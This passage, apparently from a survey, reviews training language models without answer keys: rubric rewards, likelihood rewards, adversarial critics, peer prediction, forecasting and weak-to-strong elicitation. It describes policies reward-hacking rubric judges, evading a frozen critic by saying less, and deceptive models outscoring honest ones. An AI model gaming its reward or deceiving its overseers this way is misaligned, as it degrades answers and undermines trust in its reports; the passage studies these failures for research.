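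Wrong rewards could improve a model's results in several ways, each of which gets the model to use an ability it already had. The model may learn to present its answers properly, as in Song and colleagues' first round. It may start giving its most likely answer more often, which helps on any problem where that answer was already right. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, training on a single problem that the model mostly got wrong turned its answers to two unrelated problems from wrong to right. Or training may bring out solutions that the model saw in pretraining.

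So a self-training method should beat both the starting model and the same model trained with random rewards, in more than one model family. The random-reward result shows how much any training would have achieved. The method should also be compared with the starting model's majority vote. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately can at best make it give its majority answer every time, so a score above the majority vote needs another explanation.

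One of He and colleagues' results passes this last test. They trained two models by majority vote on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% after training, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 48.9%, compared with 37.3%. He and colleagues conclude that the training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. But both models come from the family in which random rewards work well, and the comparison includes no run with random rewards, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the votes.

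## What can stand in for an answer key?

A model that judges its own answers gets no new information about which ones are right. Developers who lack an exact check can still supply some of that information from outside by listing what a good answer should contain, providing one good answer for comparison, using a tool that checks single claims, comparing what several models report, or waiting to see what happens. Most of these methods still use ground truth at some step, often because someone who knew the answer wrote something down, even though papers often describe them as working without ground truth or a verifier.

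### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of yes-or-no criteria for answers to one prompt. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion $c_j$ has a weight $w_j$. A language model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

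RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the final answer matches the key.

A rubric replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones. A judge needs medical skill to decide whether an answer is good medical advice, but mostly needs to read carefully to decide whether it tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, each made up of a practitioner-approved answer and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller ones gained the most. A rubric can bring a judge closer to meeting assumption (b) because whoever wrote it has already done much of the skilled work.

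In this study, GPT-4o and o3-mini used reference answers to write the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. GPT-4o-mini then judged a Qwen2.5-7B policy's answers to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 scores, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using one generic list of criteria for every prompt worked less well.

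A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1-to-10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

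Even without a reference answer, the rubric raised the score by 8 points over the plain judge, and the reference answer added another 4. But the models that wrote the rubrics were much stronger than the policy, so they may have contributed knowledge as well as structure. The HealthBench results also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the benchmark, and the benchmark consists of rubrics. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is more independent evidence.

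### An answer that meets every criterion and is still bad

Suppose a man asks what to do about his father, who has taken ibuprofen daily for months and now has black stools. Two answers might do as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the possibility of internal bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells him to get emergency care today | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions ibuprofen as a possible cause | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
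| Asks about dizziness or fainting | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids claiming a definite diagnosis | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.92** | **1.00** |

Answer A is short and sound. Answer B also tells the father to take aspirin for the pain on the way to hospital, which could worsen the bleeding. No criterion covers aspirin, so B gets full marks and training favours it over A.

The developer could add a sixth criterion, "gives no harmful advice", with a weight of 0.9. This only helps if the judge knows that aspirin is harmful here, which is the kind of medical judgement that the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary. Even if the judge does know, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for dangerous advice by meeting more of the other criteria. B still scores 0.81, while a safe answer that omits the ibuprofen and the question about dizziness scores 0.79.

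One alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score, so that it can treat one serious fault as decisive. This version did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, but it relies on the judge to weigh the criteria correctly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) to apply the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

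At regular intervals, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

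The team then had the panel of three models compare the policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

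The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, such criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the team ran each configuration only once. The panel consists of language models, which may share errors with one another and with the training judge.

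Gupta and Joshi separate verifier error, where the judge applies a criterion wrongly, from specification error, where the criteria miss something. A better judge fixes only verifier error. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that the strong judge roughly halved the decline in overall medical quality but didn't prevent it. Specification error may also explain some of Gunjal and colleagues' gains, because 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

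Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. As this gap narrows, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric. Within each run, the narrowing correlated closely with the panel's rubric scores (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen partway through training, while the judge's reward kept rising. However, the measure is based on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

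Several proposals aim to make criteria easier to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sorts them in advance. A program checks whatever it can extract and compare with a known target, and a judge handles only the rest. More specific criteria also increase agreement between people. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a small company's study, reports that agreement among five annotators rose from 0.42 for questions like "Is this good medical advice?" to 0.73 when the question named specific requirements (1 is perfect agreement). It reached 0.98 when the annotators ran a program and reported its result, but this mainly shows that people can agree on a program's output. Neither approach shows the developer whether advice that meets all the criteria is good.

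When some of the questions have checkable answers, developers can combine verifiable rewards for those questions with rubrics for the open ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which this combination did better than either method alone.

### Rewarding the probability of a known good answer

Some questions have a known answer that programs struggle to recognize, because people can word it in many ways. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$. The training code then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ in place of the policy's own answer and uses its probability as the reward:

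$$R(z)=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy would give the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 for 30% of the samples and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. If only one wording counts as correct, the two rewards have the same average, but VeriFree's is less noisy. The update makes good reasoning more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely in proportion to the reward $R$, so reasoning that is unlikely to lead to that answer has little effect.

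Training with VeriFree on about 61,000 questions from many fields raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a specially trained model to check the answers raised it to 65.9%. On SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, the score rose from 31.0% to 38.0% with VeriFree and to 37.1% with the checker. VeriFree did about as well as the model-based checker without needing to run one, but every reference answer in its training data was shorter than seven tokens (words or parts of words).

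Longer answers cause trouble because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens, and better reasoning raises the probability of each one from 0.90 to 0.91. Three possible rewards change as follows:

| Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer (VeriFree) | 0.00003 | 0.00008 |
| Average probability per token | 0.90 | 0.91 |
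| Log-probability of the whole answer | −10.5 | −9.4 |

VeriFree's reward is close to zero either way, so the policy learns almost nothing. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this problem by using the average token probability. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, this average distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. The average still scores correct paraphrases too low.

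*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short mathematics answers and on long answers, including proofs. Only log-probability did well on both. Zhou and colleagues had argued against it because its update makes the reference answer more likely whatever the reasoning. If the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, it learns to write 6 after that reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues nevertheless found that log-probability did at least as well as ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on short answers.

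On long answers, though, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference. The model's reasoning shrank early in training and stayed very short. The model learned from long answers mostly by imitating them, and its reasoning contributed little.

All of these rewards get their information about correctness from the reference. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which trains on proofs with a related method, also matches the model's work to solutions in the dataset. Someone has to be able to write those solutions, and if one is wrong, the method rewards reasoning that leads to the error. What the policy learns may carry over to new questions, but the reward is unavailable for any question that nobody has answered. For a research plan, an expert would have to write one good plan, and the method would reward the policy for making that plan predictable.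 A better plan that took a different approach would get no reward for being better.

### A critic that picks what to check

In some tasks, each part of an answer can be checked reliably, but there are too many parts to check them all. A short biography can contain 30 factual claims, and a program can receive an unlimited number of inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find the part most likely to be wrong, and an external tool, the validator, checks only that part.

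Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it fails. An answer is fully correct when its worst criterion passes, so the policy $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ play a game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big],\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\quad c\sim\pi_c(\cdot\mid x,y).$$

The policy writes a biography, and the critic flags one claim as likely false. If the validator finds that the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If the claim is true, the rewards are reversed. How well this replaces checking every claim depends on the critic's skill. If 3 of 30 claims are false, a claim picked at random exposes an error only 10% of the time, so the policy would usually be rewarded despite its errors.

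The validator compared claims in the biographies with Wikipedia. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences about each of 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Validator checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
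| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than the exhaustive method with less than a fifth as many checks, although the same tool supplied both the training verdicts and the test scores. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, RLAC averaged 56.6 over several benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.1 without training. It ran 97.5% fewer tests, partly because it trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

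Both the policy and the critic have to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic in a biography experiment with Qwen3-4B, the policy learned to avoid what the critic checked for, mainly by saying less. The share of true claims was about as high as with a learning critic (82.5% versus 81.7%), but the biographies contained 17.8 true claims instead of 21.6.

The validator matters even more. Replacing its verdicts with random ones lowered the share of true claims to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. The critic only picks which claims to check, and all the information about correctness comes from the tool. If the critic flags a true claim, the validator overrules it, so that mistake is fairly harmless. But if the critic overlooks a fault, the answer gets full reward.

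Without a validator, the method still relies on a judge, though the judge answers a narrower question. A calculation could settle a critic's objection that a proposed experiment has too few participants to detect the expected effect, but no tool can check the objection that the research question isn't worth studying.

### Paying models to predict one another

*Peer prediction* comes from research on how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely participant $t$'s answer $A_t$ was, before and after reading participant $s$'s answer $A_s$. Participant $s$ earns

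$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 50% to 80%, $s$ earns 0.47. If it lowers the estimate to 20%, $s$ loses 0.92, and if it changes nothing, $s$ earns nothing. Each participant's final score is the average of these amounts over the other answers and the experts.

An example shows how honesty can be rewarded. Suppose two participants each conclude "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and agree on 80% of questions. The expert knows these rates. If one participant is honest, the other earns an average of 0.19 by reporting their real conclusions, −0.64 by always reporting the opposite, and −0.22 by always saying "yes".

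The general theorem assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' conclusions are related. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by changing only its own reports. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. Real models won't share exactly the same beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that truthful reporting remains approximately an equilibrium if the pools of participants and experts are large enough, all come from the same population, and differ by a bounded amount. Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their lies.

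"Truthful" here means reporting what one actually concluded, which may be false. In the example, the 80% agreement could arise because both participants know the answer or because both believe the same myth, and the scores would be the same either way. The method gets its information about correctness from the participants, so it works when the truth is the main thing their conclusions have in common. Errors shared among models can undermine it just as they can undermine panels of judges.

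For the training test, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. The same training had little effect on a normal Llama model. This is good evidence that the score can undo deception about things a model knows, but it provides no evidence that the score can teach a model something new.

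Weaker experts often worked better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict the answers from the question alone, while a weak one has to rely on the participant's report, so a misleading report hurts its predictions more. Ordinary judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

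The method is unreliable elsewhere. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the scores correlated at 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. When averaged by subject, the scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative for general knowledge (−0.56). In one test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert gave better results, although they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

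A developer therefore has to know which expert to use and on which subjects to trust it. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. This still requires a little ground truth, and the developer has to assume that what worked on those tasks will work on the ones nobody can check.

### Waiting for the outcome

For forecasting questions, the eventual outcome serves as the answer key. A model might say there is a 70% chance that a bill will pass by March, and in March we can check whether it passed. Nobody needs to know the outcome when the model makes its forecast, and the check works just as well if the model forecasts better than any person.

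The reward has to be a *proper* score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting its true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 90% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

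Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on events that have already happened, provided they hide everything published after the forecast date. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error (the mismatch between its stated probabilities and how often events happened) fell by half. The trained model also beat a Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the best system combined seven trained models and had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. It made a 10% return in simulated bets on a prediction market, though the profit was only $52.

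Past events are useful only if the model doesn't already know how they turned out, which excludes most events from before the end of its pretraining data. Online search can also reveal outcomes. To prevent this, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) takes its questions and background articles from fixed monthly snapshots of the news.

Good questions are scarce. Only 10,000 of the 100,000 training questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* were real, and the rest were synthetic. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on 1,028 events, with a median of eight days between forecast and outcome. For comparison, it also generated 52,183 questions from news articles covering seven months of outcomes. These questions allow free-form answers, so something has to judge whether an answer matches what happened, which brings back some of the errors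 that using real outcomes was supposed to remove. Practice on events a week away may also teach a model little about forecasting a decade ahead.

Forecasts are also unusually easy to score because they normally don't affect the event. A bill passes or fails regardless of the model's forecast, so the same outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts, including those from later versions of the model. A research plan, by contrast, has an outcome only if someone carries it out. Scoring 16 plans for a single training update would mean running 16 research projects, perhaps for years, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck.

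## Can weak labels draw out what a stronger model already knows?

A model trained on most of published mathematics may be able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, even if it was never specifically trained to. Its supervisors then only have to indicate that validity is the property they want it to report, out of the many it can recognize in a proof, rather than teach it what validity is. Labels containing many mistakes may be enough to indicate this.

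Suppose a strong model can recognize whether an answer is correct, whether it is long and whether it sounds confident. A weaker supervisor labels 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and 700 of the labels are accurate. Correctness then matches 700 labels, while an unrelated property such as length matches about 500. Correctness fits the labels better despite the 300 mistakes, and a model that learns to label answers by correctness will be right more often than its supervisor.

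However, if the strong model can predict which answers this supervisor would call right, those predictions will match all 1,000 labels and so fit the training data better than the truth does. The method relies on the strong model finding the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this bet at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the supervisor's role. Each experiment had three steps:

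1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth, to see how well it can do with correct labels. This is the ceiling.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how much better:

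$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero. Because PGR is a ratio, accuracies of 70%, 71% and 72% also give 50%, though the student is only one percentage point better than its supervisor.

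The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of pretraining compute. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Intermediate supervisors |
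| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra pretraining-style training on the task's text |

The confidence bonus rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, the weak model trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a still larger one. No remedy worked on every task.

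The third row matters most for post-training because it covers the reward models that RLHF uses. Jan Leike, who worked on the study, said in the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it gives some evidence that RLHF won't scale. Once people become the weak supervisors, their labels may leave a strong model performing far below its ability. He warned that this is reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

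The experiment used ground truth to train the supervisor, set the ceiling and score the student. A developer who lacks ground truth can still train a student on people's labels, but can't calculate PGR or find out whether the student is more accurate than those labels.

### When the student copies the mistakes

With unlimited data and training, a flexible enough student would learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly, and PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this imitation well before it was complete. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language benchmarks and 5 on the preference task, but identifying the peak requires ground truth.

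More encouragingly, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes are apparently hard for a large pretrained model to predict.

Human mistakes may be much easier to predict. Pretraining text is full of human opinions and misconceptions, so a strong model can probably predict fairly well what a person would say about almost anything. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiment and the real problem. They connect it to an earlier theoretical worry about the "human simulator", a model that reports what a human would say instead of its own best prediction.

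They also point out that pretraining text contains plenty of human-level work on tasks like theirs, so the students had already seen the kind of performance the labels were supposed to draw out. For a task that no human does well, the relevant knowledge may be harder to draw out.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student must improve on its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_w$ the weak supervisor and $f_{sw}$ the student trained on its labels. With $d(f,g)$ as the average squared difference between two functions' predictions,

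$$d(f_{sw},f^*)\;\le\;d(f_w,f^*)-d(f_{sw},f_w).$$

The left side is the student's error. The last term is the *misfit*, the student's remaining error on the weak labels after training.

Suppose rent is proportional to size, so a flat of size 1 rents for 2 and a flat of size 2 rents for 4. The weak supervisor labels both rents as 5, so its average squared error is $(3^2+1^2)/2=5$. The student can only predict rents of the form "rate times size". The rate that best fits the weak labels is 3, which gives predictions of 3 and 6. Its misfit to the weak labels is $(2^2+1^2)/2=2.5$. Its error against the truth is $(1^2+2^2)/2=2.5$, which equals the supervisor's error of 5 minus the misfit of 2.5.

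The student removes only the mistakes it can't represent. It halved the error here because it could not represent the idea that size doesn't affect rent. If the supervisor had instead labeled the flats 3 and 6, overestimating every rent by half, the student would have copied the labels perfectly, and both the misfit and the improvement would have been zero.

The proof is geometric. Training finds the function in the student's set closest to the weak labels. If the set is *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and the truth lies inside it, then the lines from the trained student to the weak labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

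This argument requires four assumptions: the training loss is squared error, the set of possible students is convex, the truth lies in that set, and the student finds the best fit over all possible data. The first two hold for numerical predictions when developers freeze a network and train only its last linear layer. They usually fail for language models, because developers adjust many layers at once, which makes the set non-convex, and normally train on a loss for choosing among words or labels rather than squared error. For a task beyond human ability, nobody can confirm that the set contains the truth.

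*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) removes the first condition by extending the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also relaxes the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

The extended theorem still has the problem shown in the second rent example. A large language model can fit almost any set of labels if it trains for long enough. The misfit then goes to zero, and the bound guarantees no improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar practical conclusion, that the student should not train too long on weak labels and that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated.

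Disagreement alone doesn't show that the student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. In their tests with real molecular data, the gain generally tracked the misfit, but the simple bound on the student's error was too low. In predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the student's average error exceeded the bound for all eight weak supervisors (in one case, 1.07 against 0.90). A second version of the theorem allows for this by adding error terms for limited data and for a true function outside the set the student can learn.

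They also used the bound to choose among students trained by different supervisors, and chose the best one on two of three datasets. Anyone can measure the misfit, but calculating the bound also requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without an answer key.

### Labels that predict one another

If weak labels only point to something the model already knows, the model may be able to find it without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) proposes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

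For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)\;-\;\mathcal I(D).$$

The first part measures *mutual predictability*. The program hides each label in turn, shows the model the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. The second part, $\mathcal I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without this count, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

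Suppose the examples include "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false avoids contradictions, and so does the opposite labeling. The first labeling scores higher because the model's understanding of "harmless" makes it easier to predict.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

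1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises by some amount $\Delta>0$. If $U$ falls, keep it anyway with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ decreases over time.

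The last step lets the search escape from a bad start. At the initial temperature of 10, the search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2, but only a 14% chance once $T$ has dropped to 1. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately. The search needed two to four steps per example on average.

The table compares Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on different labels. "Golden" labels are the benchmark's own correct answers.

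| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a grade-school problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% |

People got only about 60% on the last task, so the model could use an ability its supervisors lacked. The result in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because each human training label came from one crowd worker, while each test label was the majority vote of four people.

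The mistakes in ICM's labels are also less harmful than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted golden labels until they were as inaccurate as ICM's, models did worse with them than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, they would be good for drawing out what the model believes, including its false beliefs.

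### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then tried a faster version of ICM on a production model. This version splits the examples into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group, relabels that group and repeats. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on production-quality human labels.

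The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained on ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure a stronger judge's approval rather than correctness. The experiments with reasoning judges showed that a policy can exploit a weakness that two judges share.

Direct tests of the reward models were less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 examples each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels beat its ICM counterpart on average. The human-label model scored 66% on two difficult test sets, one of them mathematical, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance. But ICM beat human labels when it could use 5,000 pairs and people had labelled only 512. ICM therefore looks most useful where good labels are scarce, though all the tests behind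 this conclusion had good labels to compare with.

The researchers also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They preferred any poem containing the word "sun", but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem includes nothing like that preference. The researchers conclude that the method can draw out only concepts already "salient" to the model, meaning prominent in how it understands the task. People would still have to check that the model has interpreted a concept as they intended.

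### Coherent but wrong

The score $U$ has no term for truth. It favours whichever set of labels the model can predict most confidently, and several sets may be free of contradictions.

Suppose there are ten claims, and a typical person would be wrong about four of them. One set of labels records what is true, and another records what a typical person would say. Neither set contains a contradiction. If the model can predict each true label from the others with 90% probability, the first part of the score, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is $10\ln 0.90\approx-1.05$. If it can predict each popular opinion from the others with 95% probability, the figure is $10\ln 0.95\approx-0.51$. The popular opinions score higher, so the search selects them, and 40% of its labels are wrong. Adding more claims of the same kind widens the gap. Stricter rules against contradiction don't help unless the popular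 opinions break them.

TruthfulQA tests something close to this, because its questions are about common misconceptions. ICM scored 90.9% on it, so the method doesn't always favor popular opinion over the truth. But those misconceptions are well known, and many web pages explain why they are wrong. A model has less basis for separating truth from opinion where nobody has yet discovered the mistake.

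*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested what happens when a dataset has a feature more prominent than truth. One of the methods tested was similar to ICM but needs less compute. It repeatedly uses the model's own labels as examples in its prompt. ICM itself wasn't tested. Other methods used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Some of these probes are trained without labels, by finding a direction in the activations that separates statements from their opposites.

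In one test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the prompt gave two solutions to a math problem and said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, presumably because it is less important to the model.

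Another test mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident only about the mathematics, but all the methods were about equally confident on both. Combining several probes helped with some of these problems, but not reliably.

Even the methods that use no labels in training used a little ground truth afterward. A probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without identifying which end is "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end scored better against the correct labels. A developer without labels would need another way to choose, and would get no warning if the probe had instead found a direction that tracks political leaning.

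### From easy tasks to hard ones

Weak labels cover the task of interest but are often wrong. *Easy-to-hard generalization* instead uses correct labels from easier tasks, where ground truth is available. A developer might train a model to recognize correct answers to school mathematics and hope that it will also recognize correct research proofs.

The model may still learn the wrong property. On easy problems, "correct" and "a competent marker would accept this" nearly always agree, so even perfectly accurate labels can't separate them. On a hard problem, a competent marker might accept a polished proof that is wrong. Which property the model applies there depends on which one it learned from the easy problems, and adding more easy problems of the same kind won't determine which one it learns.

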